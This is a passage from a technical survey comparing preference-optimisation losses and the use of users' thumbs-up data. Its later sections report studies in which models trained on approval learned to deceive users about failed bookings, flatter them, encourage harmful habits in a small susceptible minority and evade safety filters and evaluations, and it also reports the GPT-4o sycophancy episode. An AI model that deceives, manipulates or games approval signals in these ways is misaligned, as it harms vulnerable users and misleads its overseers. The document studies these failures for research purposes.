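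which is KTO's loss on a split pair with equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero, apart from a constant. APO-Zero had the highest score on summaries and was the closest of the pointwise losses to DPO on Arena-Hard, where their intervals overlap. It may also have had room to improve. The search stopped at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a fifth of the rate at which KTO's designers suggest starting.

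On the summaries, only ASFT is clearly behind. On Arena-Hard, the pairwise losses average 20.1% and the pointwise ones 15.3%, and every pairwise loss scores higher than every pointwise one. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, but not clearly with the 3-billion-parameter Llama trained on UltraFeedback. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Gorbatovski and colleagues report $p = 0.014$. This is the smallest value the test can give, since eight losses can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways and 1/70 is about 0.014.

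One proposed explanation for why pairwise losses do better than pointwise ones is that pointwise losses waste model capacity. Once a pair is in the right order, a pairwise loss mostly stops changing its scores, while a pointwise loss may keep pushing both scores towards its targets for high and low, using capacity that could go to harder pairs. If so, the gap should disappear when a task is so easy that the model has capacity to spare, or so hard that neither kind of loss works well. The results fit this explanation, but similar reasoning could easily fit many other patterns.

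Another possible reason is that all four pointwise losses compare answers with a fixed level rather than a baseline estimated from the data. BCO's shift estimates such a baseline, and in the BCO paper's tests it raised a pointwise loss to roughly DPO's level on preference pairs. The comparison therefore shows that pairs beat single answers judged against a fixed level, but not whether they beat single answers judged against a good baseline.

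The order within the pairwise group did not hold in experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues. ORPO was designed to replace SFT and alignment with a single stage, and in that form it scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 in one experiment. With a separate SFT stage first, it scored 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Adding a $\beta$, which ORPO lacks, gained another 3.5 points in their main set-up. These changes are larger than the 2.5-point gap between the best and worst pairwise losses on Arena-Hard.

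*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 100 training runs, which tested 20 variants of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with five random seeds each. On maths problems, it estimates that the choice of loss changes scores by about 1 percentage point, the choice of training paradigm by about 10, and model size by about 50. It recommends plain DPO.

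SimPO's lead over DPO has also been inconsistent. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3 again and got 30.0% for SimPO and 28.9% for DPO on Arena-Hard. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tried four learning rates and four pairs of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO on a different 8-billion-parameter model, but DPO still scored 1 point higher on average over 11 measures and nearly 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2. In tests by Matrenok and colleagues, SimPO matched or beat DPO on chat but did much worse on programming.

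In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), KTO ranks tenth of 11 on MT-Bench with an average of 8.78 over four models, while DPO is joint third with 9.05. The difference is smaller than the ranks suggest, and nearly all of it comes from Mistral 7B, where KTO scored 7.9 and DPO 8.9. On the other three models, the two were never more than 0.1 apart. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports average scores over eight kinds of question for three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. KTO tied with DPO on SmolLM (4.70) and was slightly behind on Llama 3.2 (6.31 against 6.45) and Qwen3 (7.28 against 7.39). Those runs are weak evidence about which loss is best, since SmolLM scored higher (4.84) without any of this training and ORPO's run on Llama collapsed to 2.12.

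KTO's disadvantage on clean preference pairs therefore seems real but usually small. It may rank several places below DPO because of a one-point difference in score or a single bad run.

### PPO against DPO

In early 2024, DPO held many of the best results on academic benchmarks, while the most successful products, such as ChatGPT, came from reward-model RLHF with PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that academics were running PPO badly. (This is Shusheng Xu, not the Xu of *Doubly Robust Alignment*.)

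The 34-billion-parameter Code Llama was trained on APPS, a set of programming problems, with three changes added one after another. The table shows the share of introductory problems the model solved within five attempts.

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% |
| Standard PPO | 18.0% |
| + advantages rescaled within each batch | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% |
| + reference model slowly follows the policy | 44.4% |

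The model did very badly after PPO in the second row of the table, but with all three changes it solved 9.1% of the competition-level problems, compared with 3.9% after SFT and 3.7% after several rounds of DPO. On CodeContest, a harder set, it solved 22.4% of problems after PPO, 15.2% after SFT and none after ordinary DPO.

DPO's score of zero more likely reflects a failed run than the method's ability, since the model had started producing meaningless snippets of code. PPO's reward in these tests came from running the code rather than from a learned reward model, so PPO could not exploit a reward model's mistakes. Lanchantin and colleagues later found that online DPO did as well as GRPO on maths with a similar automatic check, so preference pairs can be useful for checkable tasks.

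The chat results were closer. With Llama 2 7B on Anthropic-HH, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. PPO's lead was smaller, at 36% to 28%, against a version of DPO trained on its own newly generated answers.

Xu and colleagues also showed how much DPO depends on its data. They used SafeRLHF, a data set with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, and started from a model that had not been trained on this kind of answer.

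| Training on SafeRLHF | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after SFT on the data set's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs where both answers are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs where both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on its own answers, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Both scores come from the data set's own evaluation models, and helpfulness is measured relative to an earlier model called Beaver. The first five rows use the same loss, but their safety rates range from 55% to almost 100%. DPO could match PPO on safety, but not on safety and helpfulness at once. Dropping the pairs of safe answers removed most of the examples that taught the model to be helpful.

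### Separating the loss, the data, the reward model and fresh answers

PPO may outperform DPO because of its loss, its separate reward model, or its use of answers the model generates during training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varied some of these factors one at a time on Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, and measured the average score across 11 benchmarks.

| What changed | Effect on the average |
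|---|---|
| Preference data, across 14 data sets with DPO | From 51.5 to 61.0 (56.8 before training) |
| DPO to PPO, on five data sets | Gains of 0.1 to 1.2, averaging 0.7 |
| Reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters | From 62.2 to 62.8 |

Ivison and colleagues found that the choice of data affected results far more than the choice of algorithm. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, which has a separate grade for each aspect of an answer. The worst came from volunteers' votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, and training on it lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The researchers suggest that these volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers.

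PPO beat DPO on all five data sets, but not on every skill. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Models trained with PPO were much more likely to work through maths problems step by step without being asked, which may explain the higher reasoning score. Using a larger reward model raised the GSM8K score from 53 to 58 but changed other scores little, even though the larger model was clearly better at picking the best of several answers.

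PPO and DPO used the same preferences in this comparison, but PPO also generated fresh answers, so the 0.7-point difference combines the effects of the loss, the reward model and the sampling. Tang and colleagues, and Swamy and colleagues, isolated the effect of sampling better by keeping the loss the same. Their results, and the near-tie between GRPO and online DPO on maths, suggest that fresh answers account for much of the improvement people credit to PPO.

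Recent head-to-head comparisons have not produced a consistent winner. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, PPO was 0.24 ahead of DPO on SmolLM, 0.22 behind on Llama 3.2 and level on Qwen3. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which describes a small model for statistics, started with GRPO, found it unstable and complex, and got better results from DPO. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, summarizes the literature as showing that carefully tuned PPO with fresh samples can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks. That is a fair summary, but the tuning takes skill and there may be no benefit on easy tasks.

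### Direct losses over-optimise too

In reward-model RLHF, training for too long makes answers worse even as the reward model's scores keep rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using one reward model in place of human judges and training a second one to imitate it. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so one might expect it to avoid this problem.

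Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the data set. The policy's win rate rose and then fell as it moved away from the reference model. With a low $\beta$, which let the policy move far, the best result often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

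The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for PPO also fits these curves. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and constants $a$ and $b$, quality follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and the gain returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$. In terms of KL divergence, the best policy is therefore $1/e^2$, or about 14%, of the way to the point where the gain returns to zero. A plain quadratic in $d$ fits almost as well, so there is little reason to rely on the exact formula, but either curve implies that a developer should save and test models during training instead of keeping the last one.

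IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO or SLiC, as expected from its fixed target, and the decline was worst in the smallest model. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not remove the decline. The training loss had little relation to the win rate, so it did not predict the decline.

Part of the cause is that these losses don't control which answers gain probability. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, give the example of training a model to prefer "No" to "Never", which can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to implied rewards that don't account for answers outside the data, and finds it both with and without a reference model. But Rafailov and colleagues found that some fall in the preferred answers'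 probability went along with better summaries, up to a point. Past that point, the policy may stop giving useful answers. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes DPO policies that concentrate on a narrow set of safe but unhelpful answers.

None of these experiments included KTO, but we can partly predict its behaviour from its formula. On a split pair with equal weights, KTO's first update points in the same direction as DPO's, so it can displace probability in the same way. The two losses differ later in training. Suppose the log ratio of a good answer has fallen to −10 and that of a bad answer to −40, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference point at zero. DPO gives both answers the same small weight, 0.05, because the pair is already in the right order. KTO gives the good answer a weight of 0.20 and the bad one 0.02, so it mainly raises the probability of the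 good answer. This should limit the damage to good answers in the data, but it doesn't constrain unseen answers like "Yes", and KTO may over-optimise through those.

### Where people have chosen KTO recently

*MR-Align* (2025) adapts KTO to make reasoning models more factual. The experiments compare it with plain KTO and SFT on the same training data, using two Qwen3 models and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. One measure is how often a model's reasoning contains the right fact but its final answer doesn't. In one set of results, accuracy on a collection of factual questions was 37.3% with MR-Align and 35.5% with plain KTO. On another collection, it was 70.7% with MR-Align and 69.3% with plain KTO.

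Other projects choose KTO because of the data they have. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) labels doctors' original replies as undesirable and more soothing versions as desirable. It cites KTO's efficiency and ability to train without pairs. *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026) applies KTO to a model that translates old manuscripts directly from images, and describes the method as suitable when bad examples are noisy, sparse or only partly paired. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) runs KTO alongside SFT and DPO, with $\beta = 0.1$ and equal weights.

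In the healthcare project, every soothing reply is paired with an original, and the Arabic project splits its preference pairs to produce KTO's labels. Since both had pairs, DPO would have been at least as natural a choice, given the comparisons above. These projects show that KTO is easy to adopt, but they don't show it learning from feedback that other losses couldn't use.

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rejected both DPO and KTO because neither naturally accepts numerical scores as rewards, and the project had programs that could score the quality of each output. Setting a threshold would turn the scores into labels, but this discards most of the information. The project instead used GSPO, an online method related to GRPO. DRO and QRPO would also accept the scores.

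### Checkable and subjective tasks in 2026

Online reinforcement learning is now the usual choice for tasks with answers a program can check. *Is it RL or Data?* (October 2026) calls it a standard way to improve reasoning and names GRPO as the most common algorithm. Because the program supplies the reward, these tasks don't require a reward model, one of the main complications that direct losses were meant to avoid.

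Researchers agree less about subjective tasks, such as giving advice or writing in a pleasant style. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that methods that depend on a checking program don't extend to open-ended tasks, and that replacing the program with a learned score brings back reward hacking. According to *GOPO* (2026), researchers have explored GRPO less in this setting. GOPO uses only the order of the reward model's scores within a group, because reward models learn from comparisons and the size of their score differences isn't reliable.

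Reward models can still produce very high benchmark scores. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a variant of GRPO and a learned reward model, and reports a length-controlled win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 scored 44.7% after SimPO in the main comparison by Meng and colleagues. The two experiments used different starting models, data and scorers, so the difference can't be credited to online training. DPO is also still used where simplicity matters, as with *StatLLaMA*.

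The table matches methods to conditions. "Strong" means that several groups found the same thing in controlled tests, and "weak" means one experiment, a theoretical argument, or results that depend heavily on tuning.

| Condition | Method it favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean preference pairs, fixed data, a chat model with 7 to 8 billion parameters | DPO or another pairwise loss, ahead of KTO | Moderate: several comparisons agree, but most use UltraFeedback |
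| The same pairs, choosing between DPO, SimPO and ORPO | No clear winner, so DPO is a sensible default | Moderate: the order changes with the model and the tuning |
| An easy task or a small model | No clear winner | Moderate: most differences are within the margin of error |
| Labels on single answers, with no pairs | KTO or BCO, because pairwise losses can't use the data | Strong that they can learn from labels; weak on which is better |
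| Many wrong or contradictory labels | KTO | Weak: mainly theory and one test of its curve |
| A numerical score for each answer | QRPO if a scorer can grade new answers, otherwise DRO | Weak: few tests outside the designers' own |
| A good scorer and enough computing power to generate answers | Online training, with PPO, GRPO or online DPO | Strong for fresh answers; weak on which loss to use |
| Maths or code that a program can check | GRPO or another online method | Strong that online training helps; moderate for GRPO in particular |
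| A subjective task and a small budget | DPO on answers close to the model's own | Moderate |

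## Learning from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down

KTO is useful in practice because it can train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks that users leave for free, without preference pairs. But most users never rate answers, the ones who do aren't a random sample, and people sometimes like answers that are bad for them.

### Who clicks

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's AI chatbot give a heart to about 0.1% of messages. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use internally. The 372 developers in the sample rated only about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, probably because rating an answer interrupts their work.

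The rate was higher for BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to American adults in 2022. Jing Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report that 31% of its users reacted to at least one message, though only about 4% of messages got a reaction. The conversations they released came from people who had agreed to share them for research and who may be unusually willing to give feedback. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes another public source, a browser plugin for donating conversations with chatbots. Its users can rate a single response or a whole conversation, but when they rate a whole conversation, it's unclear which responses KTO should treat as good or bad.

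Even a low rate of feedback can produce many labels. At Meta's rate, a service that sends 100 million messages a day would collect 100,000 hearts a day. The bigger problem is that people click for particular reasons. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where users bond with the chatbot, and that people often leave one as they say goodbye. On BlenderBot 3, about 30% of users held adversarial or toxic conversations.

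Less is known about who gives this feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in 2023, of whom more than three quarters were under 35 and 63% were men. But they recruited partly through AI forums and screened other recruits with questions about giving feedback, so we can't infer from these figures how people who click differ from people who don't.

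### What silence means

A user who doesn't click is usually satisfied. In *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020), trained annotators found that when users didn't answer the agent's request for feedback, the exchange had usually been satisfying. Users who answered yes or no agreed with the annotators 97.4% of the time, partly because most of the answers were positive. The agent couldn't ask for feedback from users who interrupted it and told it to stop, and those users were often dissatisfied.

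Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge samples of BlenderBot 3's messages, including ones that no user had rated.

| User's reaction | Messages | Share that crowdworkers called good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Thumbs-down: other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |

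The unrated messages were almost as good as the liked ones. Bad messages were also more likely to get a reaction. If the crowdworkers' rates hold for all the messages, about 6% of bad ones got a thumbs-down, while 2% of good ones got a thumbs-up. As a result, only 48% of the reactions were positive, although the crowdworkers called 83% of the chatbot's messages good. KTO with equal weights would make a typical message slightly less likely, because less than half of the reactions to it are positive.

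The table also suggests that about half the thumbs-downs went to messages the crowdworkers considered good. Not all of these were necessarily mistakes, since users know better than crowdworkers what they wanted. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), an earlier report on a smaller version of the chatbot, found that crowdworkers agreed with more of the dislikes (79%) but fewer of the likes (70%). So it is hard to say how noisy these labels are.

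A developer can drop the unrated answers, which leaves this skewed sample, or count them as undesirable, as Han and colleagues did. Suppose a developer used KTO on Meta's data and counted unrated answers as undesirable. With one heart per 1,000 messages, balancing the two labels would require $\lambda_D$ to be about 1,000 times $\lambda_U$. KTO would then make any kind of answer more likely if it gets hearts more than 0.1% of the time, and less likely if it gets them less often. If farewells get hearts 0.2% of the time and correct answers about tax law 0.05%, the model would say goodbye more often and give correct answers about tax law less often. The prompt reweighting proposed in the first BCO draft could offset the difference between topics, but not the preference for farewells within a topic.

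Users also give feedback in their replies. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes a method that extracted over 170,000 pieces of feedback from conversations and used them for training. Nam and colleagues found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of the turns they studied, 13 times the rate of explicit ratings. A language model classified the sentiment, and its labels matched human labels 75% of the time.

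But replies have a selection problem too. About 7% of turns were negative and only 1% positive, perhaps because only a complaint can get the user a better answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also reports that praise is rare in two public collections of conversations. In both, prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts, possibly because some users praise a model for fulfilling requests it should have refused.

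Better interfaces may improve users' feedback. *Feedback by Design* (2026) compares ChatGPT with a system that helps users work out and express what is wrong with an answer. Users of that system gave more feedback, and it was more specific and relevant. But explaining a problem takes more effort than a click, and KTO can't use a written explanation unless someone first turns it into a label.

### Approval and benefit

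Even if every user clicked, the labels would measure what people think of an answer just after reading it. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer she doesn't understand, or pleased with a plausible answer with a subtle mistake.

There is some evidence that users approve of responses that don't benefit them in personal conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could lead users to false beliefs, or to judgments or actions that don't reflect their own values. In some, Claude confirmed users' claims that they were being stalked or watched, and in others it wrote complete romantic messages that users seemed to send unchanged. Severe cases of each kind of harm occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations they sampled. In a separate set of conversations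 that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

These are correlations, and Claude classified the conversations, though its ratings were nearly always within one severity level of a human's. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may really want to defer to a machine. But users can come to regret a conversation after they have already rated it. Some sent a message the model had drafted and then told it things like "it wasn't me", and others may have felt the same but never returned to say so. Most of those who acted on a false belief kept believing it, so they would have had no reason to click thumbs-down.

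### KTO with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer repeatedly trains on such approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, the policy talked for one or two turns with simulated users, played by another language model, who rated the conversation. The researchers then ran KTO on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations and used the new policy for the next round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the roughly 128,000 opening situations.

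| Environment | Situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and wants support | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of her sight | To claim the booking succeeded, or to talk her out of the trip |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and will enjoy it if she does | To leave out the risks |
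| Political questions | The user's question reveals her opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. KTO only raises the probability of answers the policy has already produced, so Williams and colleagues were surprised that training moved the policy so far from its well-behaved starting point. Apparently, the policy could learn which direction users would reward from small differences between ordinary answers. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, and preliminary tests with a different training method gave similar results.

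In these runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy talk, so Williams and colleagues made most of the therapy users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to harmful encouragement, the policy learned to encourage them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It distinguished the two groups by their background descriptions, which portrayed the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The result held when the model wasn't told that these users were gullible.

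KTO's tendency to favor the majority doesn't help here, because it applies only when users disagree about answers to the same prompt. Each susceptible user's prompt includes a description of that user, so the other 98% of users never rate the answers to it. The policy can therefore satisfy both groups, which earns it more thumbs-ups.

### Attempted remedies

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training set. It improved the policy's scores on tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, but those tests were poor at detecting the problem. The most harmful policies often scored about the same as the original model, and the policy that targeted 2% of users showed no difference from it.

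They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of KTO, using several instructions. In one version, the removed conversations became undesirable examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the openly harmful answers, yet the policy still learned to produce them by training on borderline cases that got through. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was worse at recognising this behaviour.

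These results should worry a developer who plans to use KTO on thumbs data and fix problems afterwards. A filter blocks some ways of earning approval, but the labels still reward any others the model can learn in training.

### From simulated users to real ones

Simulated users can show what training will do with a certain kind of feedback, but not how many real people give that feedback, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would like. Williams and colleagues accept that the action-advice setting is unrealistic. They argue that this matters less because the 2% result requires only a small susceptible minority. That is a good argument, but it also depends on real users revealing their susceptibility in what they type, as the simulated users' written descriptions did.

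The susceptible group's influence on training depends on its share of the labels, not its share of users. If 2% of users click ten times as often as everyone else, they supply 17% of the labels. People who rely heavily on a chatbot may well click more, given where Han and colleagues found hearts clustering. However, a company would normally train on many other kinds of data at the same time and run far fewer rounds.

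Williams and colleagues didn't test real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. They cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that RLHF can lead models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model give false information to everyone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in the US, the UK and India that measured whether a model's manipulation changed people's beliefs and decisions about public policy, finance and health. These experiments didn't test whether training on people's clicks would teach a model to manipulate them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) is about measuring and detecting manipulation that targets people's vulnerabilities.

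### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving real thumbs data came from reinforcement learning rather than KTO. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had noticed the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

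OpenAI trains its chat models with several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness and safety. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company also thought user feedback had probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

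Neither account says how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed that signal alone. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about thumbs data than people sometimes assume. Still, it fits the results from Williams and colleagues even though the training method was different, which suggests that the problem comes from the feedback and that replacing KTO with another loss wouldn't fix it.

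The tests before release missed the sycophancy partly because they relied on the same kind of feedback. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and compared versions on measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates. A model trained to earn approval should do well on those measures whether or not it has become sycophantic. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users' responses were positive.

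Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. In the earlier post, it said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This may be difficult. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users come back, are much harder to predict from an answer than a heart reaction.

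### Training for hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues show more precisely what user feedback does, because they changed only its weight. They trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a user would leave a heart, and raised the share of messages with hearts from 0.1% to 10% to give it enough positive examples. They used binary cross-entropy loss, as BCO does, but trained a separate network with it.

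They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They kept the weights for helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Each version of the chatbot answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
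| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. The 95% interval is 19% to 37% for the larger gain and 1% to 19% for the smaller one. Both intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one person can send many, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

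Han and colleagues express the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. The difference of 0.25 between the first and last columns is easier to interpret. By the formula, it means raters prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time, so the loss is noticeable but not severe.

The extra goodbyes came from the timing of users' clicks. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart in the training data, probably because people left hearts as they finished a conversation they had enjoyed. The reward model learned to score goodbyes highly, so the policy learned to say them more often. At the higher weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing nonsense. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

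The main effect of the training was to make the chatbot's tone more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Flattery could also do the most harm in these conversations, and counting hearts doesn't show whether the chatbot flattered users or really supported them.

### What a separate reward model is good for

Han and colleagues could diagnose much of this because their reward model was a separate network, which they could use to score chosen answers before training any policy. It gave low scores to some justified refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so they decided it was probably useful only for judging style. It also predicted how users would react to new models. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions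 from users.

| Task | With a separate reward model | With a direct loss such as KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what the labels reward | Score test answers before training the policy | Study the data, or train a policy and study that |
| Combine approval with safety | Change the weight on each reward | Change the mix of examples or their weights |
| Train the next model | Reuse the same scorer | Train again on the stored answers |
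| Judge answers no user has seen | Score them | Wait for new labels |
| Run the training | Extra networks, and usually fresh answers | The policy and a reference model |

A policy trained with KTO contains an implied reward, the log ratio, which a developer could also use to score answers. But these scores are available only after the policy has trained on the feedback, and they mix what users liked with incidental changes in each token's probability.

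Reward models also allow conditions on when a predicted reaction counts. Han and colleagues suggest counting the predicted heart only when an answer's helpfulness score is high. This should allow "bye" at the end of a conversation and discourage it elsewhere, though they didn't test it. A direct loss can't apply such a rule to unseen answers, because it has only the labels that users left.

A reward model can be trained without preference pairs and lose little accuracy. Han and colleagues took a public set of preference pairs, kept one random answer from each, and trained a reward model on the resulting labels. It was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on whole pairs, and the gap was marginal with over 100,000 examples. But as in the similar test by Zhao and colleagues, the labels came from people who had compared two answers, so a model trained on real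 clicks would probably be less accurate.

KTO is still much simpler to run. Han and colleagues needed three reward models and 256 high-end processors for one to two days per round of training. A small company with a few thousand clicks may have no realistic alternative to a direct loss like KTO. A reward model doesn't prevent sycophancy either, since OpenAI had several reward signals and still got the balance wrong. But it does give a developer more opportunities to notice the problem and adjust the weights on those signals.

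Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on both users' reactions and crowdworkers' judgments, and used it to label messages as good or bad. They then trained BlenderBot directly on those labels with a loss that makes good messages more likely and bad ones less likely. Crowdworkers called 94.4% of the new model's messages good, compared with 85.3% for the old one. KTO could also learn from labels cleaned in this way, but paying crowdworkers cancels part of the savings from using clicks.
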